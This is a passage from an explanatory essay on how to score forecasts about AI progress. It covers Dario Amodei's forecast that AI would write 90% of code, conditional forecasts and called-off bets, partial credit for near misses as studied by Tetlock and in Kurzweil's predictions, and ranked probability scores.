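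Amodei defended the forecast again in early 2026, speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He recalled saying that AI would write "90% of the lines of code", and said this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also called it "a very weak criterion". He said people had misunderstood him as predicting that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. He listed a series of harder milestones: AI writes all the code, it does 90% of today's engineering tasks from start to finish, it does all of them, and demand for engineers falls by 90%.

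Amodei is right that these are very different milestones, and the 2025 transcript supports him about engineers. But "lines" and "at least at some places" were not in the original forecast. He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, when it had been nearly eleven. That error would move the deadline from September to November or December 2025, which is another reason to work from the transcript.

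"At some places" is also too weak to count as a forecast. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, said AI had written at least 95 percent of the code at roughly a quarter of the firm's Winter 2025 startups. If Tan was right, AI was already writing 90 percent of the code at some companies around the time Amodei spoke.

The latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October for its share offering. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. Investors can sue over false statements in a share offering, so this figure deserves more trust than a remark on stage. But Montoro points out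 that Anthropic doesn't define "contribution".

The definition of "contributions" may well matter. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while the filing put daily code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Output may have risen sharply over the summer, or "contributions" may cover more than merged lines.

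There is less evidence from outside Anthropic, and much of it is older. Fortune (2026) reported in January that many software companies gave far lower figures than the leading AI labs. Its example was Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, had put the share at about 30% in April 2025.

The table applies the evidence to the first deadline. The figures for all code are rough estimates that The Information, a technology news site, published in early September 2025.

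| Reading | Best evidence for about September 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code, lines in production | 20% to 25% | False |
| All code, lines generated | About 40% | False |
| Anthropic, lines merged | About 50% a month later | False |
| Anthropic, all useful code including scripts | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | Uncertain |
| Some teams at Anthropic, lines merged | About 90% | True |
| Some companies | At least 95% at some startups | True, and probably true already in March |

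The twelve-month forecast did no better on merged lines. Two months after the deadline, Anthropic put the share at just over 80%, which isn't "essentially all". But Amodei had said only that this "may" happen, and even if "may" is read as 50%, the missed forecast earns a Brier score of just 0.25. Greenblatt complained that people often leave out the "may" and treat the two forecasts as equally confident.

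### Why four judges disagreed

The Information was the first to judge Amodei's forecast, which it took to be about all code. It asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, which cited industry surveys, gave the forecast an F and called it "wildly off the mark". A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, though any bias towards the company that made it would presumably have helped Amodei. The reporters also wrote that more than six months had passed when the deadline was still a few days away, but this made no practical difference because AI's share of code was not going to rise from 40% to 90% in a week.

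Rahul Sonwalkar, the head of the startup Julius AI, told the reporters he wouldn't have been surprised if AI wrote or drafted 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see. He thought the share was much lower for the systems behind it. Amodei might also have been right, then, if he meant only frontend code, but nothing in the transcript suggests that he did.

Greenblatt judged the forecast about a month after the deadline, using a reading more favourable to Amodei. He counted only code written at Anthropic for work that its employees do or might otherwise have done, and measured it mainly by what they merged. He left out synthetic data and code that AI systems produce during training. On that reading he thought the forecast was probably false, and he said it would look substantially worse if it covered all professional software engineering.

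Greenblatt's definition was also generous because it included code that nobody would have written without AI. If AI lets an engineer build ten extra tools for viewing experiment results, the code for all of them counts towards the 90 percent.

Jessica Taylor, who grades predictions on LessWrong as jessicata, called the forecast "false in the relevant sense" and said the number of lines was not a relevant measure. When a commenter objected that lines were a natural way to measure an amount of code, she replied that a script could easily generate a huge number of them. She said she had in mind something much closer to the code merged at particular big technology companies, and she expected AI had written less than 90% of it. Her objection is stronger against counting every line in the world than against counting merged lines, since engineers normally have some reason to accept the code they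 merge.

John Gruber gave the most favorable assessment, although he had set a calendar reminder for a year later expecting to laugh at the forecast. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (13 March 2026), he wrote that Amodei "wasn't exactly right", but that AI might well be generating 90 percent of all lines of code written that day, and probably more. He offered no data for this.

Gruber called the forecast "too facile" because it suggested that AI would write the code people used to write. He thought people might be writing about as much code as before, while AI wrote perhaps ten times as much on top, much of it for software that would not otherwise exist. At that ratio, AI would write about 91% of all code without replacing any human code.

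Anthropic's figures suggest that engineers may be writing at least as much code as before, even though Claude writes most of the total. If an engineer merges 8 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. Some of that remainder was generated automatically, so we can't tell how much people wrote themselves.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Gruber judged the 90 percent forecast six months after its deadline, by which time AI had improved a great deal, so he could be right about March 2026 and the other three right about September 2025. But by March 2026 the deadline for the "essentially all" forecast had arrived, and 90 percent would not meet it.

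The main disagreement at the deadline is over whether throwaway code counts. Greenblatt thinks most people who hear "90 percent of the code" imagine something close to merged lines. He also criticised Amodei for saying the forecast was "absolutely true" and then only partly taking it back, but noted that anyone who read the whole exchange with Benioff could have come away with nearly the right idea.

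### Greenblatt's score

Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. He took "three to six months" to mean that Amodei's median was in that range, perhaps 4.5 months, and that Amodei gave the forecast about a 65% chance of coming true within six months. The penalty for a miss is then log2(1/0.35), or 1.51 bits, and the Brier score is 0.42.

Greenblatt had predicted that it wouldn't happen, and guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. He gave no probability of his own, but a sceptic who gave the forecast a 20% chance, for example, would have given 80% to what happened, for a log score of 0.32 bits. That is 1.19 bits lower than Amodei's score, which means that the sceptic thought the actual outcome about 2.3 times as likely as Amodei did.

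A sceptic who gave the forecast a 30% chance would have led by exactly 1 bit, and one who gave it no chance would have led by 1.51 bits. Greenblatt's guess is therefore consistent with a probability between 20% and 30%, but he made it after deciding that the forecast had failed. Scorers who won't accept an executive's recollection of how confident he was shouldn't accept a critic's either, though Greenblatt was open about reconstructing his.

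The 65% also depends on how widely Amodei's probability was spread around the median. The table shows the alternatives, including the 75% default for ranges of this kind.

| Assumption | Chance by six months | Brier score for the miss | Log score for the miss (bits) | Lead of a sceptic at 20% (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 4.5 months, same chance every month | 60% | 0.36 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
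| Greenblatt's figure | 65% | 0.42 | 1.51 | 1.19 |
| Half the probability lies between three and six months | 75% | 0.56 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| 90% of the probability lies between three and six months | 95% | 0.90 | 4.32 | 4.00 |

Greenblatt's figure is near the lenient end, which seems fair for an offhand remark that began with "I think". Amodei gave no percentage for the code forecast, but earlier in the same conversation he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in another two to four years. The code forecast had a much tighter deadline, so a scorer can't simply apply that number to it, but the number does make 65% look plausible and 95% look harsh.

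The score also applies only if the forecast failed, which depends on the definition. If a scorer includes every useful script and decides that AI reached 90 percent at Anthropic by September 2025, the penalty is 0.62 bits for Amodei's 65% and 2.32 bits for the sceptic's 20%, so Amodei leads by 1.70 bits.

But that comparison is unfair to the sceptic, whose 20% was for merged lines. If asked in March 2025 about a measure that also counted throwaway scripts, the sceptic would have given a higher probability and might have agreed with Amodei. Amodei's 65% is also hard to compare, since we don't know which measure he had in mind when he spoke. A scorer who changes the definition therefore needs a new probability from each forecaster as well as a new verdict.

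## Scoring forecasts that depend on a condition

Removing a forecast's condition changes its probability just as changing its definition does. Suppose an executive says, "If regulators approve our power plant by June, there's a 70% chance we'll open the data centre by December." This is a conditional forecast, a claim that an event will happen if some condition holds. She hasn't said what happens if regulators refuse. The company might buy electricity from the grid and open on time anyway, or it might give up. (A claim such as "AGI, depending on your definition" sounds similar, but it leaves open the meaning of a word rather than a fact about the world.)

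### Calling off the bet

The usual way to score conditional forecasts follows the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's called-off bet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, he identified a person's degree of belief with the odds at which she would bet. For a conditional belief, the bet counts only if the condition holds. Under the definition in the philosophy class handout *Handout for Phil 4300*, a bet with a total stake of $100 at the executive's 70% wins her $30 if regulators approve the plant and the data centre opens. She loses $70 if they approve it and the centre doesn't open. If they refuse, the bet is called off and no money changes hands.

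The philosopher Frank Ramsey had a similar idea. He wrote that when two people argue over whether *q* will be true if *p* is, their degrees of belief "are rendered void" if *p* turns out false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* quotes the passage.

A scorer can treat the forecast like the bet. If regulators approve the plant, the scorer calculates a Brier score for the 70% as usual. If they refuse, the forecast is void and the scorer leaves it out of the average. Entering it as zero would wrongly give it a perfect Brier score.

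The rule remains proper when the forecast is voided if regulators refuse approval. Voiding only multiplies the executive's expected penalty by the chance of approval, so her best report is still her honest probability given approval, whether or not she thinks approval is likely. This assumes that she can't influence the regulators.

### Why a failed condition doesn't make a forecast true or false

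Logic textbooks use a simpler rule, under which "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. A conditional whose condition fails is therefore true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) accepts that this works well enough in mathematics, but objects that it makes every conditional with an unlikely condition likely to be true. For example, an executive could forecast that if Congress bans all new data centres this week, AI will cure cancer by Friday. If Congress passed no ban, that forecast would count as correct, and so would a forecast that AI would not cure cancer by Friday under the same condition.

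Marking the forecast false is no better. The encyclopedia gives the example of a warning, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", to someone who then doesn't touch it. The warning may have been accurate, and may be why that person wasn't hurt.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed judging a sentence like "If you touch that wire, you will get a shock" by what happens in a possible situation where you touch the wire and as little else as possible is different. An electrician can settle that by testing the wire. But when an executive forecasts that a data centre will open on time if regulators approve a power plant, the regulators may refuse. Nobody can then test whether the data centre would have opened on time with the plant, so it is better to void the forecast.

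Suppose approval has a 60% chance and the executive's 70% forecast is exactly right. Her expected Brier score is 0.21 if the scorer voids refusals. It improves to 0.16 if the scorer counts refusals as successes and worsens to 0.32 if the scorer counts them as failures, even though her judgment is equally good in all three cases.

### Dropping the condition

If the plant has a 60% chance of approval, and the data centre has a 70% chance of opening on time if the plant is approved, the unconditional probability that the centre opens on time is at least 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The probability is higher if the centre could open on time without the plant. A 20% chance of that after a refusal would add 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percentage points, for a total of 50%.

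The table compares the correct Brier score with the scores from two mistakes a coder might make.

| What happens | Conditional forecast, 70% | Condition dropped, 70% | Recorded as 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant approved, centre opens | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Plant approved, centre doesn't open | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Plant refused, centre opens anyway | Void | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Plant refused, centre doesn't open | Void | 0.49 | 0.18 |

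If regulators approve the plant and the centre doesn't open, the executive's forecast gets a penalty of 0.49, whether or not the scorer keeps the condition. If regulators refuse approval, a scorer who drops the condition can give her the same penalty for a delay that her forecast didn't cover.

Recording 42% scores her on a forecast she didn't make, even though it looks more careful. Because 42% is below one half, she is scored as if she expected the centre not to open, which reduces her penalty for a real miss and removes most of her credit for a success. The scorer also supplied the 60%. An unconditional figure is useful for comparing her with a rival who gave one, but the coder should still mark the original forecast as conditional, as a Hamilton College study of pundits did.

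### "If you extrapolate the curves"

In late 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked Amodei to estimate when powerful AI would arrive. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei replied that he was "not at all confident" and that people would crop out this caveat and repeat his dates for two years. He then said that models had gone from high-school to undergraduate level and were starting to reach PhD level, about one step a year. He said that anyone who extrapolated this trend by eye would think "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027".

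This forecast is worded as a conditional, but scoring it as a called-off bet doesn't work because the forecast can never fail. If AI's abilities keep rising along the curve until they reach expert level in 2027, then AI is at expert level in 2027, and the forecast succeeds. If AI falls short, the curve didn't continue, and a scorer would have to void the forecast.

A scorer can use a trend as a condition only if they can check it separately from the predicted event. Amodei mentioned such a trend earlier in the interview, when he said that leading companies were working with models on a scale of roughly $1 billion and might pass $10 billion in 2026. The forecast "If a company spends over $10 billion on a model in 2026, AI will reach expert level by the end of 2027" could turn out false, but Amodei didn't make it.

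He said he didn't "fully believe" the extrapolation, because companies might run out of data, fail to build large enough clusters of chips, or lose their chip supply if "Taiwan gets blown up". He thought a "mild delay" was most likely, but said powerful AI could arrive on schedule and that there were still "worlds where it doesn't happen in a hundred years". He would bet on the trends continuing, but he wasn't certain they would.

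Those remarks are a forecast, and the scorer should use them instead of the extrapolation. Amodei thinks a mild delay is most likely and a very long one is possible, so if the schedule ends in December 2027, the chance of arrival by then is probably below 50%, and 40% seems fair. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, his Brier score is 0.16. A coder who heard only "by 2026 or 2027" might record 75%, which would score 0.56.

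The podcast itself shortened the remark in the clip that opens the episode. The clip jumps from "2026 or 2027" to the worlds where it takes a hundred years, leaving out the possible obstacles, his doubts about the straight line and the mild delay. The full answer comes more than two hours later.

Other forecasters state how likely they think their own extrapolations are, which makes scoring easier. In jessicata's collection, the researcher Ege Erdil wrote that if revenue kept growing at its current rate, remote work would be fully automated within ten years. He gave that outcome about a 30% chance, so the scorer should record 30%.

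Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in a scenario they had helped to write. At that pace, the scenario's leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But they expected slower growth in computing power and staff, which would delay the leap unless AI sped up the research. Those dates shouldn't go into a dataset as their forecast because they assume the 65% pace continues.

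### Conditions the speaker left out

An executive who forecasts household robots by the end of 2026 may explain in January 2027 that she was assuming tariffs wouldn't rise. A scorer should ignore this condition, even if she is sincere, because after a forecast fails, anyone can find a condition that wasn't met. If she adds the condition before the deadline, she has made a new forecast, just as she would by changing a definition.

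A late note can be legitimate if it repeats something already on record. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, the scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded, in April 2025. That November they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. They had said so in a footnote from the start, so a scorer can apply the later medians to the original forecast.

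Forecasters also make unstated assumptions, such as that no major war will break out. A scorer shouldn't normally void a forecast when one of these assumptions fails, because an unconditional probability is supposed to include such risks. If an executive gives a forecast about robots a 70% chance of coming true, the other 30% covers everything that might prevent it.

This is less harsh than it sounds. Suppose she really meant 70% provided there was no war, and the chance of war was 5%. Her unconditional probability would have been at least 66.5%, and the penalty for a miss at 66.5% is 0.44, compared with 0.49 at 70%. An exception this unlikely hardly changes the score, and she should have mentioned any that was likely enough to matter.

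Running out of money is a realistic risk for AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said Anthropic couldn't buy computing power on the assumption that its revenue would keep growing tenfold each year, because data centres take one to two years to build and reserve. If the company bought $1 trillion of computing and its revenue turned out to be $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. An executive who understands this risk should count it among the ways to miss a date. If she wants a funding collapse to void her forecast, she has to say so beforehand.

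### "No substantial deliberate slowdown"

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, stated a condition for its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

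In the next sentence, they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, without repeating the condition. An ordinary reader would assume the condition still applied, since a slowdown that delayed the first milestone would presumably delay the second, but a strict scorer could treat the second forecast as unconditional.

If nobody slows down and the AI researcher doesn't arrive in 2027, the penalty for the first forecast is 0.46, with "likely" scored at its official midpoint of 67.5%. The penalty for a miss on the second is between 0.12 and 0.42. If a substantial deliberate slowdown happens before either milestone arrives, both forecasts are void on the ordinary reading.

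A summary can easily drop a forecast's condition. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, quoted the percentages and then wrote, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027," which omits both the condition and the probabilities. If governments imposed a long pause next March, a coder working from that summary would mark the forecast wrong, when the original forecast would be void.

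A condition can also make two forecasters seem to disagree when they don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project's figure is 67.5%. This disagreement is probably real, because Mowshowitz presents it as one and adds that a collective slowdown would make "these timelines" longer, which suggests both forecasts assume no slowdown. If Mowshowitz's figure instead allowed for a slowdown, and the chance of avoiding one were two thirds, the comparable figure for the AI Futures Project would be at least 45%, and the two forecasts might be the same.

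### Who decides whether the condition held?

"Substantial" and "deliberate" need definitions before 2027 begins. One possible definition is that at least two of the three leading American companies, by law or by agreement, stop or limit training more capable models for at least three months. A chip shortage wouldn't count, because nobody would have chosen it. The threshold also matters when comparing forecasts. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, used a similar model to predict that AI would outperform top experts by February 2029 "absent any pacing". A brief voluntary delay might void that forecast but not the AI Futures Project's.

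An outsider should decide whether the condition held, without considering whether the event happened. Otherwise a sympathetic judge who sees no AI researcher by January 2028 might conclude that the companies must have been holding back.

The timing of a slowdown can also favour the forecaster. If the AI researcher arrives in September 2027 and companies slow down in November, the forecast succeeded while its condition still held. But if there is no AI researcher by December and the slowdown starts then, voiding the forecast means it isn't counted as wrong, even though it had eleven months to come true. A scorer can prevent this by setting a cut-off in advance, for example by voiding the forecast only if the slowdown begins before October. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but setting it in advance stops anyone from choosing it to suit the result.

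### When the speaker can change the condition

The AI Futures Project wants the condition of its forecast to fail. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and mentions a plan and a post on regulation that the group published earlier in the year. If the group persuades governments to act, its forecast is void. That seems right, because a warning isn't shown to be wrong when people act on it, and forecasters shouldn't get credit for predicting something that didn't happen.

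An executive usually has far more control over whether the condition is met. If she says, "If we go ahead with the new data centre, we'll have AGI by 2028", she can cancel the data centre when the research is going badly and so avoid a bad score.

Suppose she makes ten such forecasts at 70%, and seven would succeed without any interference. Her average Brier score would be 0.21. Canceling two of the three failing projects in time leaves seven successes and one failure to score. Her average drops to 0.14, and she appears to be right 88% of the time. A friendly judge who was too quick to void her failures could produce the same record.

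A scorer who can't tell why a condition failed should publish the number of void forecasts and calculate the average score twice, counting them all as successes and then all as failures. In this example the average would be between 0.13 and 0.21, which shows how much of her good score could come from the cancellations.

Voiding can distort a record even when nobody manipulates it, because the condition's failure may be related to the forecast event. Governments are more likely to impose a slowdown if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, the AI researcher has a 90% chance of arriving if nobody intervenes, but governments intervene 60% of the time. With slow progress, the chance of arrival without intervention is 30%, and governments intervene 10% of the time.

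A forecaster who asks what would happen if nobody ever intervened gets the average of 90% and 30%, which is 60%. But interventions remove more of the fast cases, so the AI researcher arrives in only 48% of the cases that remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a similar difference with the Kennedy assassination. We can accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, while denying that if Oswald hadn't killed him, someone else would have.

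The called-off bet scores forecasts against the 48%, so a forecaster who answers 60% will look slightly overconfident. This raises the expected Brier score by only about 0.013, much less than dropping the condition altogether would. The increase would be larger if governments reacted more strongly to fast progress, and forecasters can avoid it by saying which of the two questions they are answering.

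## Partial credit for near misses and late arrivals

When a forecast fails and no unmet condition voids it, the executive can ask for partial credit, a score between full success and full failure, because the event nearly happened or came late. This is often fair. Claude's share of Anthropic's code seems to have passed 90% about a year after Amodei's deadline, a much smaller error than missing by ten years. But if a scorer gives credit whenever a miss feels close, almost every failed forecaster can argue for some.

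### Excuses from 284 experts

Philip Tetlock collected many such arguments in the study behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In a public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled watching political advisers on the left and right explain away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union in the 1980s. He then spent about two decades asking experts for probabilities. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) report in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* that he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and had gathered 82,361 forecasts by 2003.

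The experts had plenty to say when a forecast failed. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, lists seven defences. Four of them blame a flawed test, an unlikely shock, bad luck or the general unpredictability of the future. The other three amount to requests for partial credit:

- **Off on timing.** The event hasn't happened yet, but it will.
- **Close call.** The event almost happened.
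- **The right mistake.** The forecast was wrong, but the opposite error would have been worse.

The timing defence is hard to refute for one expert, because the event may still happen, but it is much weaker for a group. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes experts who complained that the questions covered too short a period for their long-run trends to show. But these experts had very different ideologies and expected different trends, so only a few could be right however long Tetlock waited.

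The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain the world with one big idea, used these defences most. Those he called foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily, made more accurate forecasts. According to LeCompte, when a forecast failed, foxes changed their views by 59% of the amount that probability theory required and hedgehogs by only 19%. When a forecast succeeded, foxes moved by 60% and hedgehogs by 80%. Hedgehogs therefore adjusted their views much more after successes than after failures, as one would expect of people who regard most of their failures as near misses.

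### Tetlock's adjustments

Tetlock rescored the forecasts as if the excuses were valid. For the "right mistake" defence he used value adjustments, which reduce the penalty for the kind of error an expert considers less serious. Suppose a security chief gives an 80% chance that an AI-run cyberattack will black out a city this year, and none does. She says a false alarm is better than a surprise. If the scorer agrees and halves the penalty for false alarms, her Brier score falls from 0.64 to 0.32.

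She may be right that the false alarm did less harm, but the adjusted score rewards her for overstating the risk. If she believes the chance is 20%, she gets her best expected score by saying 33%. It is better for her to state the probability she believes and for the city to decide whether a 20% risk justifies buying generators.

Tetlock used "fuzzy set" adjustments for near misses. A fuzzy set allows partial membership, so a near miss can count as, say, 0.3 of a success. The scorer then uses 0.3 instead of 0 as the outcome in the Brier formula. The table applies this to a made-up hedgehog and fox who gave probabilities of 90% and 60% for the same event, which didn't happen.

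| Value of the near miss | Hedgehog's Brier score | Fox's Brier score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (an ordinary failure) | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

Both scores improve, but the hedgehog's improves more because it had more error to reduce. The gap closes only if the failure counts as three quarters of a success. LeCompte reports the same pattern in Tetlock's data, where credit for near misses helped hedgehogs catch up because they had more misses, but only implausibly large adjustments removed the difference. Collins adds that adjusting for the "right mistake" didn't close the gap either. Tetlock also adjusted for question difficulty, which helped both groups, and gave extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, which didn't make up for the number that failed.

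Collins also notes that experts often used the close-call defence for their own forecasts, but almost none of them applied it to others who had predicted an event that didn't occur. Tetlock called a 1998 article on these defences "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". One reason for the double standard may be that, as LeCompte describes, experts worked out their odds as if their own view of the world were certainly correct, and demanded less of evidence that supported it. Someone who is sure that AI progress is fast sees a milestone missed by a month as an accident, but sees a rival who predicted a slowdown that didn't quite come as wrong.

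Giving one forecaster credit for a near miss should worsen the score of another who doubted the event. Suppose a believer gave a milestone 70%, a sceptic gave it 20%, and it narrowly failed. Their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.04. If the near miss counts as half a success, the believer improves to 0.04 and the sceptic worsens to 0.09, so the believer scores better on an event that didn't happen. A scorer who finds this absurd has probably set the credit too high. Adjusting only the believer's score produces a tie, which hides the problem. To be consistent, a scorer must also count successes that nearly failed as less than full successes, though hardly anyone asks for that.

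### Ray Kurzweil's predictions, graded by himself and by volunteers

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He graded the 2009 list himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Of 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" was his term for late arrivals, which he thought would come true within a few years. He counted these with the entirely correct predictions to claim a success rate of 86%.

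Stuart Armstrong, who coded the MIRI predictions, asked volunteers to grade both lists. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that their verdicts on the 2009 list were split about evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong thought this was pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead, but it is far below 86%.

For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong divided the predictions into 105 statements and sent them to each volunteer in random order. Volunteers graded each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 meaning "cannot decide". They did this in 2020 but had to judge the world as it was in 2019, because the pandemic had changed daily life in ways that might not last and Armstrong didn't want that to help or hurt Kurzweil's score. Of the 46 people who signed up with a working email address, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those graded every statement. The graders included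 Zvi Mowshowitz and Daniel Kokotajlo, who have since published their own AI forecasts.

The results were much worse for Kurzweil. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that assessors judged his predictions strongly wrong in more than half of their verdicts. Before giving the results, Armstrong pointed out that twenty years gives trends more time to overcome short-term noise. But a forecast can also fail in more ways over that period.

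Kurzweil's generosity about lateness explains only a small part of the disagreement over 2009. Without the 12 late predictions, he still gives himself a success rate of 78%. Most of the gap must come from how he and the volunteers read the predictions. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that vague wording lets charitable graders call a prediction basically true while others call it false. The commenter also pointed out that graders who misread a prediction tend to mark it false, because they are in effect grading a random statement about the future, and most of those are false.

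The graders also had to decide how to score predictions with several parts. One reader who regraded some of them put Kurzweil's success rate at 10% to 20%, whereas Armstrong had found more than half correct. The reader required every part to be right, while Armstrong allowed a grade of "weakly true" if most of the prediction was right. Neither rule is unreasonable, but the choice matters. If a prediction has four independent parts, each with an 80% chance of coming true, all four come true only 41% of the time, although on average 80% of the parts do. Splitting the text into single statements before grading, as Armstrong did for 2019, removes much of this problem.

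We still can't tell from a grade of "weakly true" whether a prediction was late, half right or too vague to judge. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so even perfect agreement among the graders wouldn't have shown whether he was overconfident.

### How credit for "close" rewards exaggeration

jessicata also uses labels between true and false. A forecaster known as teortaxesTex had predicted that a model about as good as OpenAI's o3 would fit into 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025. A Chinese model that scored similarly to o3 came out in the fourth quarter, and jessicata graded the prediction "False, but close". Another forecaster, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025. That was graded simply "False".

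In November 2026, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with the help of AI. McLau had specified a series of models as well as a year, so the forecast would be wrong even with a later deadline. But its general idea was only eleven months early, which nobody grading it around the end of 2025 could have known. Partial credit for lateness helps a forecast only if the event has happened by the time graders check it.

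Such labels are useful as descriptions because "false, but close" contains more information than "false". They cause problems when a scorer turns them into numbers. Suppose an executive believes that a robot has a 40% chance of going on sale by December, a 30% chance of going on sale in the six months after that, and a 30% chance of taking longer. She knows that the scorer will count an arrival up to six months late as half a success.

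| She states | On time | Up to six months late | Later or never | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, her real belief | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.195 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.173 |

Her best report is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55%. She scores best by telling the public that the robot will probably arrive by December, even though she thinks it probably won't. The more likely a near miss is, the more the rule rewards exaggeration, so executives have the most reason to exaggerate when a product is nearly ready, which is when they make most of their forecasts.

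A scorer who thinks a six-month delay is unimportant should extend the deadline by six months and ask the forecaster for a new probability, which in this case would be 70%. This is lenient about the date, but the forecaster still gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

### Ladders and ranked scores

Scorers can give partial credit without asking anyone to judge whether a miss was close. The simplest way is to set a series of thresholds and score each one as a separate forecast.

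Suppose an executive gives a 70% chance that AI will be answering at least half of her company's customer calls by December. She also gives 95% for at least a tenth of calls, 85% for a quarter and 20% for three quarters. If AI is answering 40% of calls in December, it has reached the two lower levels but not the two higher ones. Her Brier scores, from the lowest level to the highest, are 0.0025, 0.0225, 0.49 and 0.04, and their average is 0.14. If AI is answering only 5% of calls, the average is 0.54. If she were scored only on her forecast for half of calls, she would get 0.49 in both cases.

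A ladder of dates works in the same way, and the average is called the ranked probability score (RPS). For *n* dates it is

RPS = [(F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (Fₙ − Oₙ)²] / n

where F is the probability that the event will have happened by each date, and O is 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't. (Some versions leave out the division by *n*.) The score suits any outcomes that have a natural order, such as small, medium and large.

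Suppose that on 1 January 2027 an executive forecasts a 70% chance that a company will start selling a household robot by the end of that year. The robot goes on sale on 30 June 2028, six months late.

| Date | Her probability by then | On sale by then? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 31 December 2027 | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| 30 June 2028 | 85% | Yes | 0.02 |
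| 31 December 2028 | 95% | Yes | 0.00 |

The squared differences add up to about 0.61, and dividing by four gives an RPS of 0.15. She receives the full penalty for December 2027, but she also gets credit for thinking the robot very likely by mid-2028.

The next table compares her with a cautious forecaster, who gave the four dates 10%, 40%, 70% and 85%, and a bold one, who gave them 40%, 95%, 98% and 99%.

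| Robot goes on sale | Cautious | Executive | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| June 2028, six months late | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Not by the end of 2028 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

All the forecasters who thought the robot would more likely than not arrive by December 2027 score worse if it is late, and much worse if it never arrives. They can't improve their score on average by exaggerating, because each rung is an ordinary Brier score and an average of proper scoring rules is also proper. Each rung closes on its own date, so a scorer can settle the first two in January 2028 and leave the others open.

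With more and more closely spaced dates, the sum becomes an integral, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − O(t))² dt

Here F(t) is the probability that the event will have happened by time *t*, and O(t) jumps from 0 to 1 when it happens. The CRPS is measured in units of time. If someone is certain that the robot will go on sale on 31 December 2027 and it goes on sale six months later, F is 1 and O is 0 for those six months. The two are equal at all other times, so the CRPS is six months.

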